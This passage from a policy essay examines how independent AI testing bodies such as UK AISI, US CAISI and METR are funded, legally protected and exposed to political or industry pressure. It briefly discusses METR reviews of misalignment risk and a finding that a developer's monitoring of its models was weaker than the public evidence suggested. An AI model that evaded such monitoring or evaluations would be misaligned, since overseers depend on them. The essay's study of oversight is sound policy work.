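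The reviewers could then publish a short statement of what they checked and whether they agreed with the result, including any dissent. The agency would have a fixed time to remove secrets from the statement, but couldn't change its conclusion. An independent official with clearance could settle disputes about what counted as a secret.

All this has to fit into a review of 30 days or less. The reviewers could examine the tasks, the scoring and the threshold before a model arrived, leaving only the transcripts and repeat runs to check during the review. They would also need their clearances and access to the classified system in advance, because vetting a new reviewer could easily take longer than the review.

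## Independence from government and industry

Outside reviewers can correct a testing agency's mistakes only if they are free to disagree with it. The agency needs similar freedom from the companies whose models it tests and from the ministers or president it works for, because either may put pressure on it. It may also want the technology to succeed, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with nuclear power.

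### Safeguards that outsiders can check

A developer can influence AISI or CAISI mainly by controlling access to its models. Either institute might soften a report for fear that the company would withhold its next model. A legal right of access would remove that threat. Funding that the company can't withdraw, a right to publish without its approval, and rules for staff who move to developers would also help.

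*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control over a test's design from control over the models, computing power, data and money needed to run it. It covers twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by an international network of AI safety institutes. In these cases, evaluators who controlled the design but not the resources had at most partial independence. This is partly true by definition, because the paper counts the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Still, it describes AISI's position well, because its staff can write whatever tests they like but need a developer's permission to run them on an unreleased model.

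Ministers can replace a director, cut a budget, stop a report or move the whole agency. A statute could make this harder by giving the director a fixed term, allowing dismissal only for serious failings and setting deadlines for publishing results. Multi-year funding would make it harder for ministers to punish the agency for an unwelcome report.

An agency's own enthusiasm for AI is harder to guard against, because it can influence the agency's work without anyone giving an improper order. Legislators can at least avoid giving the agency a duty to promote the industry, and keep its leaders out of any department that has such a duty. Outsiders can also check whether the agency publishes unfavourable results about domestic companies as readily as about foreign ones. AISI is under the same office as a taskforce meant to increase the use of AI, and CAISI's mandate includes opposing foreign regulation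 of American technology.

Neither body has much legal protection:

| Safeguard | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | None of its own | None of its own |
| Leader's term | Not set by law | Not set by law |
| Funding | Taxes, with plans to 2029/30 | Taxes, decided each year |
| Publication | No statutory right, but publishes often | No statutory right, and a partial halt since June 2026 |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |

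### CAISSI's difficult year

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the center. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. According to Mitchell (2026), in the Daily Signal article *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, the department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction.

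Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time, so Burns may have lost the job for political reasons. But the department could also have had a good reason not to put a recent Anthropic employee in charge of testing Anthropic's models. Without an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether the department was protecting the center from a company's influence or interfering with the center itself.

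The White House became more involved at about the same time. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the White House's top science official, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the center, according to a report summarised by Reuters.

In June, administration officials told the center to pause its public reports on the models it reviewed while they implemented Trump's new executive order. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, described a dispute inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

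Senator Ted Budd, a Republican like the president, wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross on 26 June. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's work on AI but asked them to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings helped other researchers, and that the center's reports had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. If a statute had required the center to publish, Budd could have cited a legal duty instead of only making a request.

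Fall resigned in July, about three months after his appointment. A Commerce official told Axios that the department had always intended the appointment to be temporary, though a spokesman had announced Fall in April simply as the next director. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of the center three weeks after starting his own job. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but hadn't done so by November.

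On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two unnamed former government officials, reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An October report had described a plan to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross.

Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and neither shows that anyone changed a test result. The lack of a permanent director is much better documented and is a problem in itself, because an acting head with another full-time job is badly placed to resist pressure from the White House.

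### What the center still publishes

The center has continued to publish some research, although the Associated Press also said that it had stopped. NIST's list of the center's publications includes later guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people with a task. The center has also assessed three Chinese models since the halt. It published its report on GLM-5.2 on 17 July and a joint report with AISI on Kimi K3 on 23 July. A report on GLM-5.3 followed on 17 September, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

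But the list has no report since June devoted to an American model. When the center was still the US AI Safety Institute, it published the results of a pre-deployment test conducted jointly with its British counterpart.

The center has tested American models. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", without naming them, on the same kind of 32-step attack that Mythos Preview completed. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models step 28.5. Six days earlier, CAISI (2026) had named Anthropic's Opus 4.6 as the model closest to GLM-5.2 in cyber ability.

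The center may have good reasons to treat American models differently. Their developers share unreleased versions in confidence, while anyone can download the Chinese ones. Naming the best model for hacking could also help attackers. But even accurate reports can give a misleading picture if they all focus on the weaknesses of foreign competitors. Such reports also make the center look like a promoter of American AI, which makes its praise of American models harder to trust.

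### Could the White House make the center stronger?

Some people think that bringing the center closer to the president could give it more prominence and perhaps more money. It could use both, because its budget is small and, as Morris notes in *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*, it wasn't among the agencies listed for "Gold Eagle", a White House clearinghouse that coordinates security reviews and manages access to some AI models. A White House official also said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed why the center's leaders should be closer to the people making AI decisions.

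This argument is reasonable, and Britain's experience offers some support for it. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office in July, and four months later the prime minister read its directors' warning aloud to MPs. A tester in a department further from the centre of government might not have got his attention.

Critics told the Associated Press that the center might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Companies can pressure an agency through the politicians above it, even if the agency takes no money from industry. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's susceptibility to outside interests undermines trust in its ability to oversee AI.

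The center could have the White House's attention without giving up control of its findings. Congress could let it brief the president directly while requiring it to publish unclassified results by a deadline. An informal reporting line is worse than a formal one because outsiders can't see who gave an instruction or hold that person responsible.

### AISI's freedom to publish

AISI has no more legal protection than CAISSI, but it has published some uncomfortable findings. On 4 August it disclosed the July incident in its own cyber tests, a week after its security team noticed it. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that the models involved came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the disclosure embarrassed both AISI and two companies whose cooperation it needs.

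It is much less clear what developers can ask the AI Security Institute (AISI) to leave out. AISI says that the government's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere include commitments to work with the institute, but this doesn't show whether a company can read a report before publication, ask for deletions or delay it. AISI's partnership with Google DeepMind also provides for joint publications. These may produce better research, but they are a poor substitute for an independent assessment because a company that co-writes a paper presumably has some say over its wording.

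AISI could publish standard terms. Under these, a developer might have ten days to point out trade secrets and security details, but no right to change a conclusion. Each report would state whether the developer had asked for deletions and whether they affected the findings.

### What METR could establish

METR's reviews of Anthropic use terms like these, and show how much an outside reviewer can do without legal powers. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto their review or remove any part of it, but it removed nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic and kept all their conclusions.

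METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models had limited capabilities, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. But Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought, based on examples left out of the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

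Readers of the public report couldn't have learned that last point from it. A reviewer with access to private evidence can tell the public whether it strengthens or weakens the company's case, without revealing the details. A reviewer can also check whether the company's argument supports its conclusion. But someone who sees only the company's report can't know what the company left out, just as ONR couldn't have judged how people ran Hartlepool by reading a safety case about graphite.

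METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive non-public data as well. METR agreed that catastrophic risks were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The terms of METR's work have changed quickly:

| | October review | November review | Embedded team |
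|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal risk report | Private risk report and extensive other data | Internal tools and systems |
| Anthropic's control | Could veto the review or remove any part | Could remove non-public information | No veto over publishing the risk analysis |

The embedded team of six METR staff began working in October with almost the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside the companies, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR could tell readers where redactions had removed something important to its conclusions.

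Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it would fail the independence rules for accountants, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of them.

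METR's published criticism is evidence that it doesn't just approve whatever Anthropic tells it. But in both reviews it agreed with the company that the risk was low. A harder test would be if METR concluded that the risk was high and Anthropic wanted to keep using the model anyway. METR could publish a warning if its terms allowed, but it couldn't make Anthropic stop using the model or insist on returning the following month. A government reviewer could have a legal right to return.

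### Who should pay?

The government can fund testing from general taxation or a compulsory fee on developers, or leave developers to hire evaluators themselves. Developers have the most control over evaluators they hire, because they can choose someone else next time. A company that dislikes a report can't withhold a compulsory fee, which is why the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can get most of its income from the nuclear industry and still prosecute a nuclear company.

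Fees can give a testing agency bad incentives. An agency paid for each model it approved would have a reason to keep approving them, while one that charged by the hour would have a reason to keep asking questions. Nuclear companies already complain that they are asked too many. An annual levy based on a developer's size would mostly avoid both problems.

There are far fewer large AI developers than British nuclear sites, so losing one would remove a larger share of fee income. Suppose six companies shared AISI's planned £60 million a year equally, paying £10 million each. If one left the British market, the other five would have to pay £12 million each, or AISI would lose a sixth of its income. AISI would also have to test open-weight models from foreign companies that might never pay fees. A mixture of fees and taxes would therefore be safer than fees alone.

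Funding the agency through taxes makes it less dependent on developers but more dependent on politicians. Charging developers fees doesn't fully solve that problem, because a government can still cap what the agency spends. The law would need to let the agency keep the fees and spend them without asking ministers for approval each year.

Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, proposes funding a research institute through an endowment that the donor can't take back. He thinks government bodies are politically fragile, citing the US AI Safety Institute, which lasted less than two years in its original form. His institute would have about fourteen scholars and cost $12 million a year, which would require a $300 million endowment paying out 4% annually. At the same rate, the UK's AISI would need £1.5 billion. Wallsten's institute would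 study companies and governments without needing access to their models, so it couldn't replace a testing agency. Being outside government doesn't guarantee survival either, since Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024.

### The three models under pressure

A regulator with its own experts is in the strongest position against developers, because the law can give it access to their models and make them pay for its work. But a president or minister then needs to pressure only one organisation to influence both the assessment and the decision. The NRC has a statute and commissioners with five-year terms, yet Trump dismissed one of them in 2025. An in-house team may also share its government's hopes for the industry. British ministers want more reactors, and ONR now promises to be less risk averse. That could mean fewer pointless requests or weaker scrutiny, and it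 will only be possible to tell which from ONR's individual decisions.

A separate technical body can protect its assessment from whoever makes the decision, as France's IRSN did, especially if it can publish before the regulator decides. But it still needs a legal right of access to models and protection from the minister who controls its budget.

A contracted laboratory's independence is more at risk from its sponsor than from developers, because the sponsor sets the questions and decides whether to renew the agreement. A sponsor that wants to use AI widely in its own research may also prefer favourable results. The contract could reduce these problems by giving the laboratory the right to publish an unclassified summary and any disagreement with the agency. It should also stop the sponsor from ending the work early because of a finding.

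### Does the form or the law matter more?

AISI and CAISSI have similar legal forms, and neither has legal protection. Yet in 2026 AISI published an incident report that embarrassed its main partners, while CAISSI had to pause reports on the models it reviewed. Organisational form and legal protection therefore can't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that their governments wanted different things, so AISI's freedom to publish could disappear under a less sympathetic prime minister.

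A statute can at least slow a government that changes its mind, as IRSN's legal status did in France, but the dismissal at the NRC shows that legal protection can also fail.

Rost provides a little more evidence that legal duties and powers matter. In his comparison of six ways to govern AI, he rated the US Food and Drug Administration "strong" on accountability for its work on AI medical devices, citing its public decision summaries, outside advisory committees and power to recall products. The agency has in-house reviewers, but a separate technical body could publish summaries and consult outsiders just as well. This is one analyst's rating, and Rost acknowledges that others might score the cases differently.

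Legal protection seems to matter more than organisational form in whether a tester can withstand pressure, but the evidence is thin. The 1974 breakup of the Atomic Energy Commission can't show which matters more, because Congress changed both at once. A better test would be for Parliament to give AISI a statute without changing its staff, budget or place in government, so that researchers could compare its behaviour before and after. AISI's move to the Cabinet Office, which brought no new legal protection, is a rough test of changing organisational form alone.

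For either comparison, the agency would need to publish a list of every evaluation it completed, with completion dates, even if it kept the results secret. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published it nine days later. If reports on American models took months or never appeared, outsiders could ask why. They could also count how often developers refused access, how often ministers or companies asked for changes, and how many directors left before the end of their terms. The most informative cases would be those in which the agency had unfavourable findings about a company that its government wanted to succeed.
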